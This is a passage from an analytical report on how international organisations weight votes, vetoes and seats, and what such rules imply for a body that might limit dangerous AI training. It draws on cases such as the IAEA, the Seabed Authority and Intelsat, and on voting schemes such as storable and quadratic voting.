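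Even an honest bargain may not suit later conditions. Macé and Treibich's weights depend on what each country could get alone, which changes as countries gain and lose power. The Security Council's vetoes have not changed to match. An enlargement in 1965 added elected members but kept the same five vetoes. James notes that proposals to add Japan, or to replace the British and French seats with one for the European Union, have not advanced. Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so each can block the removal of its own veto.

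### Payments, exits and narrower vetoes

The other four states could keep the stake weights and pay A 1.25 per vote instead of giving it more votes. A would then get 5, the total would stay at 7.625, and the four would share 2.625 instead of the 1.625 they would share if A had three votes. Payments could also persuade outvoted members to comply. But Maggi and Morelli point out that a country might vote against a proposal it likes in order to collect compensation, and that countries that owe compensation may refuse to pay. When members care too little about the future, no payment scheme works and unanimity is still the best rule.

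A right to leave can reassure a country that fears being trapped. In 1919, 35 of the 49 Republican senators were willing to support the League if a statement made clear that Congress could withdraw the United States. President Wilson refused. An exit clause might have done more than the veto to bring the United States in. With dangerous AI training, however, an easy exit lets a developer escape a limit just when it begins to matter. A long notice period would help if the limit stayed in force throughout and the developer obeyed it.

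A veto could expire after a fixed period, which would prevent permanent privileges. But if A could still get 5 alone and only 3.75 under stake weights, it would leave on the day its veto expired. Expiry works if A's outside option is likely to get worse or membership is likely to become more valuable. Maggi and Morelli's model gives some reason to expect the value of membership to rise. In the model, as an organisation gains opportunities to admit new members, its value to existing members never falls, so the best rule may change from unanimity to majority but never back. They cite the European Union and the international standards body ISO as organisations that made this change.

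Founders can also limit what a veto covers. At San Francisco, the Australian delegate Herbert Evatt accepted a veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting, but not over discussion. He also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. The final Charter exempted procedural decisions and required parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. But the great powers also declared that they could veto any decision on whether a question was procedural. If a body gave A a veto only over new limits on training, someone other than A would need to decide what counted as a new limit.

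## How have existing organisations turned stakes into seats and votes?

A state with a lot at stake may settle for less than a veto. Founders of international organisations have offered such states reserved seats, separate votes in small groups, or extra votes. How much protection these give depends on the exact rule.

### Seats reserved by capability

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A 35-seat Board of Governors runs it. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. These designations currently fill 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22, almost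 all by region.

A designated seat guarantees a place on the Board but no extra votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so if all 35 members vote, the 13 designated members need five others to pass anything. They can block the budget by themselves, because it needs a two-thirds majority and 12 votes against are enough to defeat it.

The founders disagreed from the start about how to allocate seats on the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board, and that Egypt wanted countries claiming superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Governments then favoured the measures that suited them. Belgium, a uranium producer, claimed that producers had a right to a seat. In 1977, the United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography, and Niger replied that it would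 be absurd for the regions that mined much of the uranium to go unheard. A working group tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on the criteria but not on how to weight them.

The Board has made room for powerful newcomers much faster than for weaker members. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to give it a designated seat. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian members had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In 1977, Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but only 15% of the Board's seats.

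In 1999, the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a Board of 43, but the change takes effect only once two-thirds of the agency's members accept it. By 2025, 68 had accepted it out of the 120 required. The number required rises as new members join, and was 96 in 2007. Eight members accepted between 2017 and 2025, and at that pace the remaining 52 acceptances would take about another 50 years.

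The change also requires a list assigning every member to a region. No such list exists, partly because Arab members objected to sharing a region with Israel. Members outside every regional group can't stand for election. Kazakhstan was excluded for three decades until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference, and Mayhew counts 12 members that are still excluded.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a council of 41 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives each region a fixed number of seats and reserves 16 of the 41 for the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. This protects countries whose factories are open to inspection. The council usually decides by a two-thirds majority of all members, not just those voting, so a decision needs 28 votes in favour and an absence has the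 same effect as a vote against. Fourteen members are enough to block a decision, so the 16 industrial members could do so together.

These seats are less secure than the IAEA's, because the convention reserves them only "as a rule" and lets regional groups consider other factors. Russia has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, but it lost its bid for re-election to the council in November 2023. However, the convention gives every member the right to serve in rotation, which the IAEA's statute does not.

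### Chambers in the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, each of the 36 members of its Council has one vote, but the Council also counts votes separately within four groups, called chambers. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of seabed minerals, states from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Of the other 24 seats, six go to developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries, and 18 are used to balance the regions. The developing states among these 24 members form the fourth chamber.

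The Council of the International Seabed Authority first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, an ordinary substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and can be blocked by a majority of any one of the chambers into which members are grouped. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, expected developing countries to hold 22 to 25 of the 36 seats, which might have given them two-thirds on their own. The chambers prevent them from overruling the countries that would pay for the mining or buy the minerals.

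The default is different when the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan. The Council must then approve the plan unless two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber, are against it. If the Council doesn't decide within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The table assumes that all 36 members vote.

| Decision | What it needs | Smallest group that can prevent it |
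|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision of substance | 24 votes and no majority against in any chamber | 3 members of a four-seat chamber |
| Rejecting a mining plan that the commission recommends | 24 votes and a majority in every chamber | 2 members of a four-seat chamber |
| Amending the mining regime | No formal objection | 1 member |

An ordinary proposal can therefore fail with 33 votes for and 3 against, while a mining plan can go ahead with 2 votes for and 34 against. Developing states can also block an ordinary proposal, but they need more votes. Wolfrum cites an American estimate of 11, which implies that their chamber has 20 or 21 members. A state outside every chamber can block a proposal only if 12 others oppose it too.

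The rule for mining plans protects investors from political refusals. The same rule would be dangerous in an AI council, because two developers in a four-seat chamber could get a training run approved even if every other member opposed it.

The Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules, so members could block mining by never agreeing on them. To prevent this, the 1994 agreement lets a state whose company plans to mine demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider any pending application. Nauru made this demand in 2021, and the Council had not finished the rules when the two years ran out.

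### Double majorities for donors and recipients

The members of funds for global environmental problems include countries that pay and countries that receive the money. A double majority rule, which requires a proposal to win two separate counts, can stop either group from deciding alone.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first, a vote to tighten the limits on a listed chemical needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption. This weighted votes by stake and favoured the rich countries that used most of the chemicals. The London Amendment of 1990 created a fund to help developing countries comply and replaced the consumption test. If consensus fails, a decision now needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Tighter limits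 adopted by vote also bind the parties that voted against them.

The fund's Executive Committee uses the same test with seven members from each group. If all 14 vote, a two-thirds majority takes 10 votes, so the separate majorities change the result only when one group votes 7 to 0 in favour and the other votes 4 to 3 against. The separate majorities matter much more in a vote of all the parties, because about three-quarters of the parties count as developing countries and could reach two-thirds without any donor's support.

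The boundary between the groups is the weak point. China still counts as a developing country under the protocol, although its economy and chemical industry have grown enormously since the founders set that boundary.

The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, gives recipients 18 seats on its council and donors 14, Wolfrum reports. The recipients' seats are divided among regions, while donors group themselves guided by their total contributions. Under the facility's 1994 founding instrument, a proposal passes a formal vote only if the countries in favour make up 60% of participants and have provided 60% of contributions. Donors that have given more than 40% of the money can therefore block a proposal, as can any group of more than 40% of the countries.

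In the five-state example, A made 35% of the contributions, B 20%, C 30%, D 12% and E 3%. C, D and E want a limit on AI training. They are three of the five states but made only 45% of the contributions, so the limit would fail under the facility's rule. If B joined them, it would pass with 65%. A and B can therefore block a limit together, but neither can alone. Of the 32 possible combinations of votes, 11 pass a proposal, compared with 16 under a simple majority of equal votes.

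The facility counts all the contributions a country has ever made. This rewards early donors and makes it hard for one country to buy influence quickly, but a new donor gains weight slowly even if it now pays the largest share.

Founders can also divide the votes between groups in advance. According to Wolfrum, the International Fund for Agricultural Development gave 600 votes to each of three groups: rich industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. The last group shared its votes equally, while the other two distributed most of theirs by contribution. No group had a majority, so every decision needed votes from at least two groups.

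### Votes by use at Intelsat

Intelsat owned and managed the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, with votes in proportion to expected use. The estimate of use counted international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this inflated the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

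The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

The change from 12.5% to 8.5% meant that Europe could no longer block a proposal on its own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, which left 31.4% for the Europeans. At first, the United States therefore needed some European votes. After 60 days, it could go ahead without them if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed. The other members could never pass anything against the United States, because they had only 39.9% between them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

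Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought reports that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since reducing the US starting share of 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. A floor of 50.5% would require a starting share of about 60.8%.

In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from an American company to Intelsat by 1979. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share kept falling, to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s.

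According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, the new Board could pass a substantive proposal with either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three members, whatever their weight. The United States had previously held a veto of its own. Its 40% of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority, but to block a proposal it now needed three other members to join it in opposition.

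### Did powerful states join, and could the rules change?

| Organisation | Major power that stayed out | Main protection for weaker states | What changes without an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | None | 22 elected seats | Which states count as most advanced |
| OPCW | None | Regional seats and rotation | Which states hold industry seats |
| Seabed Authority | United States | Developing-state chamber | Which states qualify as consumers, investors or exporters |
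| Ozone fund | None | Majority of developing countries | Very little |
| Global Environment Facility | None | 60% of participating countries | Shares of total contributions |
| Intelsat | Soviet Union, which launched a rival system | Need for partners' votes | Shares of use |

The United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority, as it had stayed out of the League of Nations, despite a favourable voting rule. UNCLOS Debate traces the idea of chambers to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. The 1994 agreement adopted chambers and also reserved a consumer seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention entered into force, which was the United States. The American president sent the agreement to the Senate, which has never approved it. The government of the day had therefore evidently accepted the voting rule, which counts against the suggestion in Forethought's overview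 that the United States stayed out because it did not get weighted votes.

The United States committed itself to the international satellite system that became Intelsat before it had consulted its partners or had a serious plan for running it. It wanted to beat the Soviet Union to a global network and win goodwill in developing countries, so it may have been willing to take part with less than the majority of votes it received. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the other parties had agreed to the ozone fund, which gave developing countries money as well as an equal say over how to spend it. Neither case shows how much the voting rule mattered apart from the other benefits of joining.

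Weaker states can also be protected by rules other than voting rules. Developing countries had little influence over Intelsat's early decisions because the United States, expecting them to demand one vote per country, kept them out of the first negotiations. But Intelsat had to charge every country the same prices, so when competition in rich countries pushed prices down, poor countries paid less too.

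Criteria such as "most advanced" or "largest investors" let seats move as stakes change, but someone has to apply them. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board chooses the designated members, so states that already have seats help decide whether they keep them. Iran has complained that this makes some states' membership almost permanent. The Seabed Authority's criteria are more precise but still open to dispute. A consumer state must account for over 2% of world consumption or imports, but Wolfrum notes that the text doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to any one mineral or to an average. The American seat is an exception and can't move, because the agreement ties it to the size of economies on a single date.

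Intelsat's founders avoided the IAEA's problem by requiring from the start that a new agreement be negotiated later. The United States accepted this because it cared most about early decisions, especially which kind of satellite to build, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. A country that expects its lead to grow has less reason to accept a temporary majority, since it could wait and demand better terms.

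## Can countries be made to show how much they care?

A fixed voting weight reflects how much a country usually has at stake, so it doesn't account for a country caring unusually strongly about one decision. Azrieli and Kim showed that asking governments how much they care about a single proposal doesn't help if they can't pay, because each would exaggerate. To learn more, a body has to make governments that claim to care strongly give up either money or influence over other decisions.

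### Storable votes

With the European Union in mind, Casella (2005) proposed in *Storable votes* that committee members be allowed to save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version in which each member has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add on any proposal it chooses, and the side with more votes wins.

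Suppose the five states vote on a limit on AI training, a system of inspections and a register of chip sales. The table shows their stakes, with a minus sign where a state opposes a proposal. The states' average stakes are still 6, 5, 2, 4 and 2. Under storable votes, each state has three bonus votes and puts them all on the issue it cares about most.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | One vote each | Fixed weights | Storable votes |
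|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | −11 | −4 | +1 | +8 | +4 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 8–11 | Passes 9–5 |
| Inspections | −6 | +10 | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 2–3 | Fails 9–10 | Passes 5–3 |
| Chip register | +1 | −1 | −4 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 12–7 | Fails 3–5 |

The total benefit is −9 with one vote each, −5 with fixed weights and +5 with storable votes. The best possible total is 9. Storable votes let B win the inspections and C stop the register, but the training limit passes when it should fail, because E's stake of 4 gets as many votes as A's stake of 11. Bonus votes show which issue matters most to a state, but not whether it matters more to that state than to another. In this example, multiplying each state's votes by its fixed weight would make the limit fail by 29 to 26 and leave the other two results the same.

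A state that spends bonus votes on a minor issue has fewer left for a major one, so it has a reason to be honest about how much it cares. In Casella and colleagues' model, members always do best by casting more votes when they care more. But the model assumes they don't know how much the others care. If A could predict the votes in the table, it would see that the training limit was going to pass anyway, so it would use its bonus votes to block the inspections by 6 to 5. The total benefit would drop to −5. This is a serious problem because governments often know each other's positions well.

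Casella and colleagues tested storable votes on students at two Californian universities, in groups of two, three or six. The students voted on two or three proposals in a row, and a computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal. They learned each later proposal's value only after voting on the previous one. Compared with one vote per proposal, storable votes raised the group's benefit by 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but lowered it by 3% in groups of three. The students rarely followed the optimal strategy exactly, but most cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to bring the results very close to the theory's predictions.

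Small groups with an odd number of members can do worse with storable votes than with simple majority voting. Members cast all their remaining votes on the last proposal, however little they care about it, so one member who has saved votes may overrule several who have not. Simple majority voting also works well in these groups because it never produces a tie. For five voters and three proposals, Casella and colleagues calculated that storable votes would achieve 85.7% of the possible gain over random decisions, compared with 88.3% for a simple majority. If the five agreed in advance on how strongly they had to feel before using bonus votes, they could reach 91.8%, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. Casella expects storable votes to help if there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or they make enough decisions together.

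### A limited budget of strong claims

A body could also let its members state how much they care but limit how often they can claim to care a lot. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) analysed this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Each member reports its preference on every issue, and its reports must match the frequencies that the body expects. If the body expects a state to care strongly about half of all issues, the state must claim to care strongly about exactly half. The body then treats the reports as true and chooses whatever is best for the group.

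Suppose two states always disagree, and each has 1 or 2 at stake with equal probability. The state that gets its way receives its stake, and the other gets nothing. If they decide each issue separately, both always claim to have 2 at stake, so the body can only flip a coin, and the total benefit averages 1.5 per issue. Always siding with the state that cares more would raise the average to 1.75. If the states decide issues in pairs and each may claim 2 only once per pair, the average is 1.625, half of the possible improvement.

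With more issues, the result approaches the best possible one. A state may still have to lie, for example if it cares strongly about more issues than its budget allows. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that the share of forced lies falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of issues, so halving it takes about four times as many issues. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original paper but confirmed that the share of lies becomes negligible.

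The theorem requires preferences to be independent across states and across issues. The body must also know how often each state cares strongly. If the body makes decisions one after another, states must be patient enough to value the later decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein let members reject the whole package of decisions, but not individual ones, because a member could otherwise make false claims and then opt out of the results it disliked. States that can ignore any decision they dislike could do the same.

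In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2008) tested the budget in a laboratory. In each round, two people disagreed about a project, and each would earn either 30 or 60 pence from getting their way. Without a budget, people who met a new partner each round overwhelmingly claimed the higher value. When each person could claim it at most 20 times in 40 rounds, they captured nearly all of the possible gains. Engelmann and Grimm warn that someone has to enforce the budget, and that a party can ask for a larger one by claiming to care about almost everything. A government negotiating its budget would have an incentive to do this.

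### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, members buy votes, either with money or with an artificial currency called voice credits. A member that casts v votes on a proposal pays

cost = v².

One vote therefore costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and six cost 36. The side with more votes wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain in *Quadratic Voting* why v votes must cost v². If a member has a stake of u and thinks one more vote has a probability p of changing the result, that vote is worth 2pu to it, because it would gain u instead of losing u. Once it has v votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs 2v per vote, so it buys votes until 2v = 2pu, or v = pu. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to stakes, and the side with more at stake wins. If the cost were v³, a member with three times the stake would buy only 1.7 times as many votes, and if it were v^1.5, nine times as many. As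 the cost gets closer to a fixed price per vote, the result depends more and more on the one member with the most at stake.

In reality, p differs between members. Lalley and Weyl (2014) proved in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that the resulting loss disappears as the number of voters grows. Sometimes a voter with extreme views on what looks like the losing side buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. Such voters become very rare in large electorates, but we can conclude little from the proof about a council of five.

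There is some evidence that small groups can still benefit from buying votes. In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) let groups of three or eleven people buy votes at a quadratic cost and gave each person a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid. In groups of three, majority voting lost 22% of the possible benefit and quadratic bidding lost 7%. In groups of eleven, the losses were 28% and 13%. After trying both systems, 18 of the 20 larger groups chose bidding. People with little at stake bought more votes than the theory predicts, but they also benefited most because they received payments from those who cared more.

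If votes cost real money, rich countries can buy more of them. If an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to a country with five times the income, as logarithmic utility implies, that country will buy five times as many votes for the same stake. Voice credits avoid this, but someone has to decide how many each country gets. If every country gets the same number of credits and casts votes in proportion to its stakes, quadratic voting gives the same three results in the example as storable votes, including the mistaken limit on training.

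For each of the five states to have as many votes on each issue as it has at stake, the body would have to give A 158 credits (11² + 6² + 1²), B 117, C 18, D 74 and E 18. Credits must grow with the square of a state's stakes, so a state with three times as much at stake on every issue needs nine times as many. Quadratic voting with credits can show how a country divides its concern among issues, but the body must already know how much the country has at stake overall.

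### A test on California's ballot

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tried both systems on political questions that people already cared about. In May 2016, they asked 647 Californians about four propositions on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on infrastructure bonds. Each person said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. Half then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting that let them cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2.

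About 74% of those with a bonus vote used it on the proposition they had rated most important. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although according to the theory, only 24% should have. Neither system changed the result of any of the four votes.

To see how often a minority might win, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers. Averaged over four assumptions about how people use their votes, storable votes let a minority win at least one proposition in 35% of the samples, and quadratic voting did so in 30%. Storable votes raised the share of the possible benefit achieved from 71% to 85%, and quadratic voting raised it from 94% to 98%. However, these differences were not statistically significant. Among the samples with a minority victory, the total benefit fell in 11% under storable votes and 31% under quadratic voting. The results are encouraging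 for referendums, but each sample had over 300 voters, who didn't bargain with each other or know how the others would vote.

### Trading votes

States can act on how much they care without a new voting rule, by promising to vote for each other's priorities. Suppose each of the five states has one vote. C agrees to support inspections, and in return D agrees to oppose the chip register. Inspections now pass and the register fails, both by three votes to two. C gains 6 from the trade and D gains 4. The total benefit rises from −9 to +5, the same as under storable votes.

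But A loses 14 from a deal it had no part in. If A had 20 at stake in the inspections instead of 6, C and D would make the same trade, and the five states together would lose 14. Trading partners consider only their own stakes, so a trade can easily do more harm than good.

Buying votes for money has the same problem. To defeat the training limit, A and B need to pay C only slightly more than 2, because C has just 1 at stake, no matter how much D and E would lose. Casella and Sanchez also explain that a vote is worth buying only if it might be decisive, which depends on who holds the others. They cite research showing that in a large electorate, a competitive market for votes would produce worse results than simple majority voting.

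Paying for votes within a country is bribery or election fraud, but states can legally buy each other's votes under international law and do so fairly routinely, according to *International Vote Buying* (2013). In 2003, for example, the United States pledged Angola millions of dollars in connection with a Security Council vote that would have prepared the way for the invasion of Iraq.

Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, argues that the evidence does not justify measures against vote trading. He examined the Security Council, the General Assembly, the WTO and the International Whaling Commission, and found important benefits in several cases but only ambiguous evidence of significant harm. He also distinguishes decisions about preferences from decisions about judgement, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risks. A state that trades its vote on how to share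 the costs of inspection may be showing what it cares about, but if it trades its vote on whether an AI system is safe, the other states lose its honest opinion.

### Blocs and decisions that happen once

Blocs can exploit a quadratic price. Ten votes cost a single state 100 credits, but three allies can split them for about 33 in total, since each pays only for its own share. Weyl (2015) estimates in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that collusion usually reduces efficiency, but only slightly in plausible cases. Collusion is a much harder problem when three members of a five-member body form a bloc. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism resists collusion by replacing members' reports with random ones when the reports fit a suspicious pattern, but governments seem very unlikely to accept random votes on their behalf.

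A one-off decision about a catastrophe is an even greater problem. Goeree and Zhang note that a budget of votes has no effect when there is only one decision, because everyone casts all their votes on it. The same is true if a decision is so important that every state puts it first. If all five states had one regular vote and three bonus votes, each would cast four, and the result would be the same as with one vote each.

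The result could be worse if the decision comes as a surprise, because D might have used its bonus votes on inspections the year before and have only one vote to cast against A's four. Under Casella and colleagues' rules, everyone can see how many votes the others have left, so A could also wait until D had used its bonus votes before proposing a dangerous project. Founders who want storable votes should therefore restrict them to routine decisions and use a fixed rule for anything that could cause a catastrophe.

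Quadratic voting with money works for a single decision, but only if every state can afford the votes it wants. A poor state that faces destruction might spend everything it has and still be outbid. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions until it has been tested more on a smaller scale.

### Packages and compensation

Diplomats have long used issue linkage, which means negotiating several issues as one package. A state shows that it cares about one issue by giving up something on another. Linkage does not require voice credits or a known distribution of preferences, and the issues can come before different bodies. For example, a state could accept a limit on AI training in return for better access to chips or foreign markets. Linkage can therefore help with a one-time decision if the states have other business with each other.

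Engelmann and Grimm's experiment suggests that repeated dealings are not enough to make people honest. Honesty did not increase significantly when the same two people stayed together for all 40 rounds, but it did when people in groups of four could choose their partners and see how often each had claimed to care strongly. They think the main difficulty was that both partners had to understand the possible gains and tacitly agree on how many strong claims were fair. Governments can negotiate that number openly, and a government that calls every issue vital may find it harder to attract partners.

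States show how much they care more directly if those who want a decision have to compensate everyone who loses from it. In the example, B and D would together gain 26 if inspections passed, while A, C and E would together lose 16. Any total payment between 16 and 26 could leave all five better off. If states start with one vote each, so that the training limit passes, A and B would together gain 30 from dropping it and the other three would lose 26. A deal is possible here too, and it would correct the mistaken outcome under storable votes.

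States could still spoil such a deal by exaggerating their losses. If C, D and E demanded more than 30 to drop the limit, A and B would refuse, and the worse result would stand. A and B would also rather buy only C's vote than pay all three states, so the body would need a rule requiring any deal to compensate every state that loses from it.

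## What changes when countries vote on a level instead of yes or no?

Many decisions about a shared danger require choosing a number, such as a price on carbon emissions, an amount of artificial cooling or a limit on computing power. A yes-or-no vote is a poor way to choose a number because the result depends so much on who writes the proposal. Suppose each of the five countries that wanted cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 dislikes a level more the further it is from its ideal. If there is no cooling now and the country that wants 10 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can get almost 4. An offer of 3.9 would pass three to two because the countries that want 2, 3 and 10 all prefer it to no cooling.

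### The middle country decides

If countries can keep proposing alternatives, the winning level is 2. The countries that want 0, 1 and 2 vote for it over anything higher, and those that want 2, 3 and 10 vote for it over anything lower. Weitzman (2017) credits this median voter result to Duncan Black in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The countries don't need to hold repeated votes, since each can submit its ideal level and an official can pick the middle one.

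The median also gives countries no reason to exaggerate. If the fifth country claims to want 100 instead of 10, the middle level is still 2. If the body used the average, honest votes would produce a level of 3.2, and the fifth country could raise that to 10 by claiming to want 44.

However, the median doesn't take into account how far other countries' preferred levels are from it. If a country's harm grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it prefers, the best level for the group is the average, 3.2. So a median vote can fail to protect a minority of countries for which the wrong level would be a disaster.

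### Different majorities for more and less

Too much of something may also be worse than too little. Weitzman built this into the voting rule he proposed for solar geoengineering. If a person's ideal level is x and the actual level is y, that person's loss is

λ(y − x) when y is above x, and (1 − λ)(x − y) when y is below x.

The number λ measures the relative harm of setting the level too high. When λ is 3/4, a level one unit too high is three times as bad as a level one unit too low.

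Suppose the body raises the level slightly, and let F be the share of people who already have as much as they want or more. Each of them loses λ per unit, and everyone else gains 1 − λ. Raising the level therefore does more good than harm as long as

λF < (1 − λ)(1 − F), or equivalently F < 1 − λ.

If setting the level too high is k times as bad as setting it too low, λ is k/(k + 1), the same fraction as the efficient threshold for a yes-or-no vote. The body should stop raising the level once F, the share of votes held by countries that want that level or a lower one, reaches 1 − λ. Weitzman proved that the body will end up at this level if raising the level takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes only 1 − λ. If λ is 1/2, this is the median preferred level.

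The table applies such rules to the five countries, each with one vote. A country loses 1 for each unit of cooling below its ideal.

| Votes to raise the level | Votes to lower it | Level chosen | Total loss if too much is equally bad | Total loss if too much is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 34 | 102 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
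| 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Letting any country raise the level alone leads to free driving, by far the worst outcome in both columns. The other rules differ much less from one another, so adopting any of them matters more here than choosing the best one.

The low threshold for reductions is essential to the design. If the body required four votes to change the level in either direction, it could get stuck anywhere between 1 and 3, depending on where it started. Under Weitzman's rule, the starting point doesn't affect the final level.

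Weitzman proposed a permanent assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to their population. Increasing geoengineering would take three-quarters of the votes, while reducing it would take only one-quarter. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that broke them, and a court would settle disputes. He chose three-quarters somewhat arbitrarily, and suggested that a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. Ideally, countries would agree on this long before any of them was ready to start cooling the planet.

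He called the proposal almost surely naive and couldn't explain well why countries would agree to be bound by it. But he thought they might find it slightly easier to agree on than emissions cuts, because cooling is so cheap that they wouldn't first have to argue about who pays.

The model also leaves out the harm that changing the level can do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C, but only for a year or two, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If countries with a quarter of the votes could stop a large cooling programme, they could bring back years of suppressed warming quickly. A real assembly would probably need to limit how fast the level could fall.

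### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave like free drivers. Students in Bologna played in groups of six two-person teams, with instructions that didn't mention the climate. In each group, two teams had an ideal level of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. Each round, a team received 150 units of money and paid 4 for every unit it chose to add to the group's level. It also lost 10 for every unit by which the group's total was above or below the team's ideal.

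The best total for the group was 6, which was also the median ideal, but the actual average was 9.8. The teams that wanted 10 supplied 86% of the production and earned about 115 per round, compared with 70 for the teams that wanted 2. Free driving hurt some teams badly, but the groups still achieved 82% of the best possible earnings. A median vote would have chosen 6, but this experiment did not include one.

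In other groups, teams could also pay to undo what others had produced. The average level fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum because teams spent money cancelling out each other's efforts and the level swung wildly. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds and at or below zero in about 23%. The power to retaliate was therefore a very poor substitute for a rule. In a follow-up, *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let teams pay each other to produce less. In theory this should have solved the problem, but it had only a modest effect.

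### One carbon price for everyone

With emissions cuts, the problem is free riding. Weitzman's proposed World Climate Assembly would deal with this by voting on a single minimum price for carbon emissions, binding on every country. Each country's votes would be proportional to its population, and a simple majority would decide. Each country would collect the price itself, for example as a tax, and keep the revenue, so its only real cost would come from emitting less.

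Suppose there are five identical countries, and a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted anywhere does $8 of damage to each of them. A country that sets its own carbon tax will choose $8, because it ignores the $32 of damage to the other four. But if one price applies to all five, each tonne the country cuts comes with four tonnes of cuts elsewhere. It is then willing to spend up to $40 to cut a tonne, so it votes for a price of $40, which is efficient because it equals the total damage from a tonne.

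A country's wish to pay less is offset by its wish for the others to pay more, which Weitzman calls a countervailing force. Separate emissions caps have no such force, because each country gains from making its own cap as loose as possible. Countries also have to negotiate each cap separately, and if the caps are tradable, a great deal of money depends on them. At $40 a tonne, permits for the world's emissions in 2015 would have been worth about $1.4 trillion.

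Countries could instead vote on total emissions and divide them among themselves using a formula agreed in advance. *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly* (Weitzman, 2015) compared this with voting on a price and found that a price was likely to cause less distortion and be easier to enact.

When countries differ, they no longer all want the efficient price. If damage rises steadily with emissions and emissions fall steadily as the price rises, a country's preferred price is

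efficient price × (its damage per tonne ÷ average damage) ÷ (its cuts per dollar ÷ average cuts).

"Cuts per dollar" means how much a country's emissions fall when the price rises by a dollar. A country that suffers twice the average damage wants twice the efficient price, and one with twice the average cuts per dollar wants half the efficient price.

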